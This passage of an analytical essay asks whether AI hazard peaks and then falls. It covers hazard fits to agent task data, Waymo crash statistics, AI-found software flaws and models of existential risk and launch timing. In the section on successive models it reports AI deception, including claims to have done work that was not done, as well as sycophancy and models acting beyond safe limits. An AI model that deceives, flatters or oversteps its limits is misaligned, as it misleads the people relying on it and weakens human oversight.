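In January 2026, Hamilton fitted the Weibull model to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Each doubling of progress through a task therefore cuts the hazard rate by 24% when k = 0.6, by 7% when k = 0.9, and by about 35% for people. Larger and more powerful models had a much lower hazard overall, but not a lower k. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting their errors as they go.

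Suppose three workers each complete half of all one-hour tasks but differ in k.

| Shape | Success on 7.5-minute tasks | On 1-hour tasks | On 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| k = 0.6 (many AI agents) | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

Hamilton's analysis changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A lower k is an advantage on long tasks but a disadvantage on short ones, so high reliability is further off than he had thought. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could do tasks of almost nine minutes with 99% reliability if its hazard were constant, but only tasks of about half a minute if k = 0.6.

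Even that figure depends on which curve we choose. METR's logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull, and Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven models. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle of the data but diverge at the ends. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one.

### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

Hamilton also points out that task length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data. Ord warned in a 2025 footnote that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of work. Mixing easier and harder tasks could make a constant hazard look like a falling one, as in Proschan's air-conditioner records.

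Later work makes this explanation look more likely. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with the time a task takes people, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours. Success rates barely fall between two and 30 minutes, but that is poor evidence that agents stop making mistakes after the first two minutes.

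Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve alone can never settle the matter. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k is the true shape within a task. If Z varies enough between tasks, any true k of 0.6 or more can produce a fitted Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. A constant hazard would fit exactly as well as a falling one, and so would a hazard that rises steeply. In this model, Hamilton's estimates are only lower limits on k.

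Running the same agent on the same task more than once can narrow the range. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is e^(−2Z(t/s)^k), which equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Two successes on a one-hour task are therefore as likely as one success on a task of two hours if k = 1, four hours if k = 0.5, or about 1.4 hours if k = 2. The length of the matching task gives k, even when tasks differ in difficulty.

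Zhao applied this method to METR's records and found no evidence in any of the main analyses that the hazard falls within tasks. In the newer of METR's two data releases, the median estimate of 1/k was 0.66, which means a k of about 1.5 and a rising hazard. For nine of the ten strongest agents, the entire 95% interval implied a rising hazard. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, and dropped those whose length an expert had estimated, none of the ten agents had an interval that excluded a constant or falling hazard. Zhao reports that an anonymous paper under review independently found corrected values of k above 1.

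Both results assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task, which METR's data cannot test. Zhao tested the same kind of assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous answer. An open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 problems eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. The gap was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b. For both models, the largest part of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

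Longer tasks can be harder from the start, which is different from a hazard that rises as the work goes on. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models, the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The paper attributes this to errors that are linked between steps, but harder openings would produce it too. It also argues that success falls faster with length than a constant hazard implies. That is true of one of its models, Qwen3 30B, which completed 22% of long tasks when a constant hazard predicted 33%. But average success over all ten models fell more slowly than a constant hazard implies, from 76% on short tasks to 51% on tasks about four times as long, where a constant hazard would give roughly 34%.

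The clearest evidence of a hazard that rises during a task comes from comparing the two halves of single runs of Zhao's arithmetic problems. If the hazard were constant, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing the first 24. It was far lower, so on at least some problems the hazard was higher in the second half. When Zhao supplied the correct answer to step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to the level of a short task. The experiment can't show whether the fresh start or the shorter list lowered the error rate. In either case, if someone can check the intermediate answer, splitting a task this way could reduce errors, much as replacing a worn part on schedule reduces breakdowns.

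Nobody yet knows whether the hazard rises or falls during realistic work. If it falls, an agent that has done well for an hour deserves more trust in the second hour, but if it rises, people should break the work up and check it at each stage. Very long runs remain largely unmeasured. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and METR (2026) finds that its results depend increasingly on analysts' choices as agents approach the limit of its tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) asks whether small errors in an agent's notes and files could build up over days of work, which would be the closest an unchanging model can come to wearing out.

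A failure in these experiments means only that the agent did not complete its task. An agent with harmful goals, whether its own or set by someone else, would be more dangerous if it failed less often. The hazard to civilisation could therefore rise as this hazard rate falls.

### Driverless cars

The failures of driverless taxis are unusually well documented. American regulators require operators to report crashes, and Waymo, an operator owned by Alphabet, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Waymo says that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas where it compares them with human drivers. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets.

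Those figures average over every mile since the beginning, so they respond slowly to change. Waymo's earlier version of the same page covers 170.7 million miles up to December 2025. Subtracting its totals from the later ones makes it possible to calculate the rate for the miles added since.

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, to December 2025 | On miles added by June 2026 | Human drivers |
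|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | not included | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.61 | 3.77 |

The injury crash rate fell in all four areas with earlier figures, and by about 15% overall. But the published rates imply only 122 injury crashes in the first period and 61 in the second, so the 95% interval runs from a 38% fall to a 15% rise.

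Over a longer period, the cars' advantage over people has hardly changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Over 271.3 million miles, the reduction is 82%. Insurance records from between those two totals are consistent with a large advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

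The very early record is too short to reveal a peak. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), estimated 64 in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. The definitions may differ, and two crashes in a million miles are consistent with any true rate between 0.2 and 7 per million. Like the US Navy's maintenance records, this record starts late. IIHS attributes another 25 such crashes to Waymo cars with a person supervising, and Waymo tests every new version of its software before release. Many early-life failures therefore happened before the driverless record began or only in testing.

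### New cities and new reporting rules

Expansion to new cities has not visibly raised the crash rate. Atlanta's rate of 0.81 crashes per million miles is above the fleet average, but it is based on about seven crashes in 8.6 million miles, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. Atlanta is also a dangerous place to drive, and Waymo's cars had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there, compared with 65% fewer in Los Angeles, where Waymo has driven nearly eight times as far. In Austin, the rate appears to have fallen after the first 10.7 million miles, but the numbers are small, with seven crashes in those miles and four over a similar distance afterwards.

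Waymo's crash comparison still covers only its five older areas. It leaves out newer cities such as Dallas and Houston, where Waymo began carrying passengers in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. It also leaves out freeways. Because Waymo pools all its software versions, the effects of a better version and a harder city could mask each other.

Waymo's total number of injury crashes rose by half with the newly added miles, which would look alarming without the mileage, but the rate per mile fell. Changes in reporting can also distort the count. In October 2024, Waymo began reading the case notes for injuries of unknown severity and counting those too (Waymo, 2025). In June 2025, the US regulator stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, so the number of reported crashes would fall even if the cars drove as before. Waymo no longer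 compares its minor crashes with those of human drivers.

General counts of AI incidents are not adjusted for how much AI is used, and no fixed rule determines what gets reported. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. One entry, the OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), records a security company's warning that businesses are adopting AI agents faster than they can control them. No agent had failed, but the entry counts as a hazard because weak controls could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor is useful for finding new kinds of problem. It cannot be used to calculate a hazard rate, because its total rises when more people use AI, when journalists write more about it, and when companies publish more warnings.

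Waymo's record also shows that rare disasters are much harder to measure than common accidents. The published rates imply three crashes with a serious injury or death by December 2025 and still three by June 2026. Driving 100 million miles without another is encouraging, but there would be about a one-in-six chance of that even if the rate had not changed. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. If 271 million miles are too few to measure fatal crashes, the record contains almost no information about the risk of a catastrophe for civilisation, which would in any case start differently from a car crash.

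### Successive models

Deception and unauthorised action are more plausible precursors of an AI catastrophe than car crashes are. If developers apply what they learn from one model to the next, the rates of both should fall with each generation.

Failure rates have sometimes fallen from one model to the next. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that deception, which includes claiming to have done work that the model had not done, had dropped from 4.8% of responses in its earlier reasoning model, o3, to 2.1%, on conversations typical of real use. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement, the rate of sycophantic responses dropped from 14.5% to less than 6%. The deception figures are more useful for estimating a hazard because they come from ordinary conversations. If people asked for about 2.3 times as many responses, the number of deceptive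 responses would return to its earlier level.

A year later, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic models acting well beyond safe limits, but it gave no rates, so it can't show whether the improvement continued. Fortune objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it shifts responsibility from the companies to the software.

Withholding a model that does badly in tests is a form of burn-in. If companies withhold their worst models, misbehaviour rates among released models will fall even if new models are no safer when they come out of training. To tell whether developers are getting better at making safe models, outside evaluators would need results for the withheld models too.

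The trend across generations is unclear because most of the available figures aren't comparable. Developers change their tests as models improve, partly because a test that every model passes is no longer informative. A new test may be harder, give the model more tools, or count behaviour as deception that the old one ignored. A rise from 2% to 6% between two such tests could therefore come from a better test, even if the model is no worse. A fall can also mislead if the newer model is better at recognising tests or was trained on similar examples.

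Many companies publish too little for any comparison. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 leading AI agents had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agents themselves. Evaluators could learn much more by running old and new models side by side on some tests that they keep secret and unchanged. They would need to give the models the same tools and amount of time.

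Even a perfect record of this kind would barely constrain the chance of catastrophe. Suppose AI agents carry out 10 billion tasks a year and the yearly hazard of existential catastrophe is 1%. The average chance per task is then one in a trillion. A billion tasks without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance per task above about three in a billion, 3,000 times higher. Falling rates of deception would justify a lower estimate only if researchers could show how often deception leads to a loss of control, which no developer has measured.

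## Cyberattacks as a test of the transition-period claim

Cyberattacks offer a test of the transition-period claim because they happen every day and most victims survive, whereas nobody can check a prediction about a single catastrophe in time to use the answer. People who apply the claim to cyberattacks expect AI to help attackers first, because the world's software is full of old flaws that nobody has found. They expect defenders to then use the same AI to find and repair those flaws, making software safer than it was before.

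### The prediction

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme set up instead, in which about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to repair important software before similar models became common. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) records that the company invited about 150 more organisations in June.

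On the day of the launch, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that attackers might have the advantage in the short term and "the transitional period will be fraught", but in the long run "defense capabilities will dominate". Their precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program millions of random inputs to find ones that make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them to find flaws. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to use AI to fix flaws before new code ships, which would give them a head start that attackers cannot match.

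*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same long-run forecast, though it calls the restricted release partly a publicity stunt.

Fuzzers are an imperfect comparison because they change slowly. Defenders who run one for long enough find most of the flaws it can detect. But AI models keep improving, and Carlini and colleagues see no reason to think they will stop. Defenders might finish repairing the flaws that one model can find just as the next model exposes others.

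### Whether the flaws run out

The prediction depends on whether repair drains the stock of flaws faster than new code refills it. Let S be the number of unrepaired flaws in software that people use. If programmers add n flaws a year and repair removes them at a yearly rate r, then after t years

S(t) = n/r + (S₀ − n/r)·e^(−rt)

where S₀ is the stock at the start. However large that was, the stock eventually settles at n/r. The number of successful attacks depends on the stock and on how easily attackers can exploit each flaw.

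Suppose software contains 100,000 flaws, and each year programmers add 10,000 and repairs remove 10%, so the total stays constant. AI then makes each flaw five times as likely to lead to a successful attack and raises the repair rate to 40% a year. The table shows attacks as a multiple of their level before AI.

| New flaws per year | At the start | After 2 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
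|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (people use AI to write much more code) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.75 |
| 10,000 (no change) | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 2,000 (AI catches most flaws before release) | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

Repairing flaws four times as fast brings attacks below their old level only if new code also has fewer flaws. The table also assumes that attackers improve only once. If their ability doubles again, the stock of flaws has to halve to keep attacks at the same level.

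Long before AI could find software flaws, researchers were asking whether the flaws run out. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied seven and a half years of changes to OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Of the flaws reported, 62% were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, which suggests that they were running out, but their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

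Twenty years later, Mythos Preview found an OpenBSD flaw that dated from 1998. It had gone unnoticed through most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and two decades of scrutiny since. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs of the model, costing under $20,000 in total, also produced several dozen other findings. The earlier fall in reports may therefore have shown only that people were running out of flaws they knew how to find.

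The same thing has happened over a few months with the web browser Firefox. Anthropic reported in a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found that a program often has a quiet period after release, before anyone reports a first flaw. They attributed the length of this period mainly to how familiar people were with the program, rather than to the quality of its code. An AI that can become familiar with a program in hours could end the protection this period gives new software, so defenders would have to find the flaws before release.

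### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The number of publicly recorded software flaws has more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another count reached 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people searching with AI. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) adds other causes, such as record-keepers clearing old backlogs and researchers examining projects that few people had looked at closely. The surge is therefore mostly evidence that people are searching more, rather than that software has become worse.

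Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws that its models find in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
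| Still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported flaws more than six times as fast as maintainers patched them. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

Critics count fewer repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a review by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the higher figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is therefore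 the better measure of repair, though the backlog is large on either count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, but a repaired flaw looks unrepaired there until its entry changes. Both companies have an interest in the argument, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data about flaws.

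People repair flaws much faster in code they own. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The open-source figures also leave out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. More flaws have therefore been fixed than the table suggests, but outsiders can't tell how many more.

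In open-source software, repairs are limited by how much time people have to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October, and that people had reviewed only about 6,000. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed by November. Anthropic has also begun sending unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and judged six to be minor, with nine still to assess. False alarms leave maintainers less time for repairs, and some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

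Another approach is to prove that software lacks a whole class of flaw. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs. A proof covers only the property it states, and someone has to check it again when the code changes. But it rules out flaws that nobody has found yet, including those that only a more capable model would find. If proofs became routine for new code, they would reduce the rate at which new flaws are introduced, and that rate matters most in the long run.

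### The rise in attacks

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%. If that share holds while the total number of recorded flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

Other lists show a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit, showing that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to that catalogue by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 added by the same point in 2025. Google's researchers, who use a narrower list, counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, Google's total for 2026 would be about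 67% higher than for 2025.

These figures all show attackers exploiting more flaws, but they only partly support the prediction that AI would first help attackers use old, undiscovered ones. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers exploiting serious, already public flaws faster. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

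Attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. Of the 442 publicly recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to the company, it knows of two that attackers have exploited. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But attackers do not announce the flaws they find, so these counts consist mostly of flaws that defenders found first.

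A first-year rise in cyberattacks does not show which pattern they will follow, because attacks start at five times their old level in every row of the stock-and-flow table, including the row in which they later fall to a quarter of the old level.

### Readings that would separate the patterns

Talos expects the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would fit a front-loaded hazard, but the count could also level off because reviewers had run out of time or maintainers had stopped accepting reports. A better test would have each new model search the same software as its predecessor, after maintainers had fixed the flaws the predecessor found. If three successive models found 270, 90 and 30 flaws at the same cost, the supply of undiscovered flaws would probably be running out. If each model found as many as the last, better models would be finding flaws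 that earlier models missed as fast as maintainers fixed the known ones.

Researchers can use duplicate reports to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search a program independently and find 400 and 500 flaws, with 100 in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 500 are probably about a quarter of all the flaws such teams can find. That puts the total at about 2,000. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November. VulnCheck treats this as a sign of failure, because findings that wait too long for action lose their value when someone else reports them first. It could also be an early sign that searches are overlapping more. The ledger is not enough to establish this, because the searches may not be independent. Easy-to-find flaws also turn up in both searches, which makes the number remaining look smaller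 than it is.

If the hazard is front-loaded, the backlog of unpatched flaws should eventually fall because flaws are being repaired rather than because fewer are being reported. The time it takes to protect users matters just as much, since they remain exposed until they install a patch. Anthropic put the average time to write a patch for a serious flaw at two weeks. In October 2026 the credit-rating firm Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Cutting that to one month would help little if attackers could exploit a flaw within a few days of its disclosure.

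The most direct measure is the number of successful attacks per exposed system, such as break-ins per 1,000 hospitals a year, with "break-in" defined the same way every year. Counts of exploited flaws are a poor substitute, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against a million computers. If the hazard is front-loaded, the attack rate should peak, fall below its pre-2026 level, and stay there when more capable models arrive. If the hazard is persistent, the rate might level off above its pre-2026 level or climb again with each new generation of AI.

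In the most favourable row of the table, attacks take about four and a half years to return to their old level, so two bad years would not refute the prediction. But after two years attacks would have halved in that row, while in the least favourable row they would have fallen by only 14%. The speed of the fall could therefore start to distinguish the patterns within a few years.

### Harms that nobody can repair

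If defenders win, that will be some evidence for Shulman's claim that aligned AI can hold off misaligned AI, because it will show that people with powerful AI can protect a large, badly defended system against opponents with similar tools.

But computer security favours defenders in ways that other fields do not. A company can copy one fix to a billion machines at almost no cost, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Testers can often confirm a software flaw by making the program crash, but there is no equally simple test for a hidden goal in an AI system. Most victims of a cyberattack can also restore their systems and learn from what happened, so defenders can lose many times during the peak and still bring the hazard down afterwards. Defenders against an existential catastrophe would have to get through the peak without losing once. Some losses in computing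 are permanent too, since no patch can recover stolen medical records or a stolen copy of a dangerous AI model.

Software is unusually easy to repair, so defenders could well win in computer security even if the hazard from advanced AI is persistent. A loss would therefore be stronger evidence than a win. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of winning if the hazard is front-loaded and a 60% chance if it is persistent. Someone who starts with even odds should raise the probability of a front-loaded hazard to 60% if defenders win, and lower it to 20% if they lose.

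## How the shape changes priorities

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more when the years that follow are safe. If civilisation will face the same danger again next century, saving it this century gives it, on average, only a little more time. The shape of the hazard therefore affects how much effort people should put into reducing risk now, how soon they should launch advanced AI, and which protections they should build first.

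### What a safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad measures the future in units of v, the value of one century of human life, and counts a century only if humanity survives it. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r

That comes to four centuries when r is 20% and 999 centuries when r is 0.1%.

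Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, while later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r. Survivors keep this century, worth v, and have a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The cut is therefore worth

f·r × v/r = f·v

A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century whatever r is, because the level of risk cancels out. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the cut saves the world two times in 100, but the world then lasts only five more centuries on average. At a constant 1%, the cut saves the world one time in 1,000, and the world then lasts 100 more centuries on average.

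A tenth of a century of everyone's life is still a great deal. Thorstad argues against the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes, such as relieving poverty. That claim fails if risk is constant, because even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century. If each century is worth more than the last, the gain is larger, but a large gain still requires low risk. When the Nth century is worth N times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth half as much as this century if risk is a constant 20% per century, and 50 times as much as this century if it is 0.2%.

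The answer changes if the danger ends. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% in every century after that. A world that survives this century keeps v. It also has an 80% chance of surviving the next, which adds 0.8v, and of reaching a safe period worth 999v, which adds about 799v. The total is about 801v. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% makes that future two percentage points more likely, so the cut is worth about 16 centuries, or 160 times as much as under constant risk. (A sentence in the draft of Thorstad's paper gives 160 centuries for this case, but the paper's own table has 16.)

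The table gives the value of the same 10% cut, in centuries, for other dangerous periods with a risk of 20% per century.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to get through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

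The later risk in the table is the risk from all causes. Suppose AI brings a 20% risk this century and none afterwards, but other dangers carry a 5% risk every century. AI hazard is then completely front-loaded, yet cutting it by a tenth is worth only about 0.4 of a century. If the other dangers carry a 0.1% risk every century instead, the same cut is worth 20 centuries. *Summary*, an online account of a later paper by Thorstad, describes the same effect for biological disasters, where the estimated value of prevention drops sharply once the calculation includes other causes of extinction.

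### When a small chance of safety dominates

Someone who doubts that the danger will end may still have to act as if it might. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad's own figures illustrate this. If there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% per century, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.1% per century after two dangerous centuries, then cutting this century's risk by 10% has an expected value of 0.26 centuries. The unlikely scenario accounts for more than 60% of that value. If the later risk in that scenario is 0.01%, the expected value rises to 1.7 centuries, and the scenario accounts for 94% of it.

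Thorstad objects that anyone can invent an unlikely scenario with enormous stakes. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to endless Christmas carols, and gives it a probability below one in 10^100. The time of perils hypothesis deserves a higher probability than that, but he sees no reason to start at 1%. In the versions that produce the highest values, risk must be very high now, drop within a few centuries by a factor of 10,000 or more, and then stay low for a million years or longer. He also warns that each repeated use of this argument makes the whole case less likely to be true. If a case depends on three independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

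Yetter-Chappell answers that Thorstad cannot treat his scepticism as the default and demand that everyone else argue against it. Yetter-Chappell finds Shulman's case for eventual stability reasonably plausible, and notes that people insure their homes against fires they do not expect.

Shulman names particular mechanisms, which no one has done for the carols, so a probability of one in a trillion would be hard to defend. But no one has measured it at 1% either. The 16-century figure depends on risk falling from 20% to 0.1%, a much smaller fall than in the versions Thorstad attacks. With that fall, the dangerous-but-brief future accounts for more than half of the expected value if its probability is above about 0.6%, and less than 2% of the expected value if its probability is one in 10,000.

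But a safer imagined future can always make up for a lower probability. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the same cut would be worth about 16,000 centuries, and a one-in-10,000 chance of that future would again dominate. Expected value then depends mostly on the most extreme scenario a person gives any weight. Some philosophers avoid this problem by ignoring very small probabilities. The thresholds Thorstad lists run from about one in 100,000 down to five in 10^16, so none would exclude a 1% chance, though they would exclude some of the most valuable scenarios.

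### How long to wait

Delaying a dangerous launch gives researchers time to make it safer, but other dangers continue in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this choice. Let p(t) be the chance that a launch in year t is safe, and b the yearly hazard of existential catastrophe from other causes before the launch. A safe launch ends all existential risk, and an unsafe one is itself the catastrophe. The chance of a good outcome is

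e^(−bt) · p(t)

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at the proportional rate b and raises the second at the rate p′(t)/p(t), where p′(t) is the yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch. It is therefore better to wait as long as p′(t)/p(t) is greater than b, and to launch when the two are equal.

If the launch risk starts at q and falls at a continuous rate s, then p(t) = 1 − q·e^(−st), and the best time to launch is

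t* = (1/s) · ln(q(s + b)/b)

If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 30 years when the background hazard is 0.1% a year and about eight years when it is 1%. By then the launch risk is about 1% in the first case and 9% in the second. The table shows how damaging a wrong guess about the background hazard can be.

| Wait before launch | Chance of a good outcome, background hazard 0.1% a year | Background hazard 1% a year |
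|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 8 years | 90% | 84% |
| 30 years | 96% | 73% |
| 60 years | 94% | 55% |

Waiting thirty years is the best option in one column and worse than launching immediately in the other. Governments may also disagree about which column applies. A government that believes it faces a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed by a rival has reason to launch at a 9% risk, even if humanity as a whole faces a background hazard of only 0.1% and would do better to wait.

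Binder's model makes the hazard front-loaded by assuming that a safe launch ends the danger. If a yearly hazard a remains after the launch instead, the chance of surviving to some distant year L becomes e^(−bt) · p(t) · e^(−a(L−t)), and people should wait until p′(t)/p(t) has fallen to b − a. Only the part of the hazard that the launch would remove counts against waiting. If launching lowers the hazard from 1% to 0.5% a year, the best wait grows from eight years to 14. If launching doesn't lower the hazard at all, people should wait for as long as research keeps making the launch safer. Expecting a dangerous transition followed by safety can therefore support an earlier launch than expecting the hazard to persist.

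### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom asks a narrower question, which is what launch date would give people who are alive today the longest and best lives. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x then raises life expectancy if

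(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure also depends on the world being safe after the launch. If AI left a lasting 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, life expectancy would be about 93 years instead of 1,400, and the acceptable launch risk would fall to 57%. At 2% a year, the acceptable launch risk would be about 17%. Above roughly 2.4% a year, even a perfectly safe launch would not be worthwhile.

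Bostrom's formula for the best launch date is nearly the same as Binder's, but its background hazard is ordinary death instead of existential catastrophe. That hazard is 2.5% a year for someone with 40 years left. With a 20% launch risk falling by 10% a year, people now alive should wait about eight months, compared with eight or 30 years in the examples above. If the risk starts at 50%, they should wait over nine years. They should also launch early when safety research makes very little progress, because more people die during the wait and the launch doesn't become much safer.

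Bostrom's models give no weight to future generations, so human extinction is only as bad as the deaths of everyone now living. He acknowledges this limit and leaves the perspective that includes future generations for later work. Their exclusion explains most of the gap between eight months and 30 years, since ordinary deaths do not threaten the survival of civilisation. The average also hides conflicts among people now living, because the old and sick gain from an early launch while the young and healthy have time to wait for a safer one.

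The results also depend on superintelligence being the only way to live much longer. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50% initial risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If medicine had already lowered death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would last 6.3 years.

### A pause with the finished system in hand
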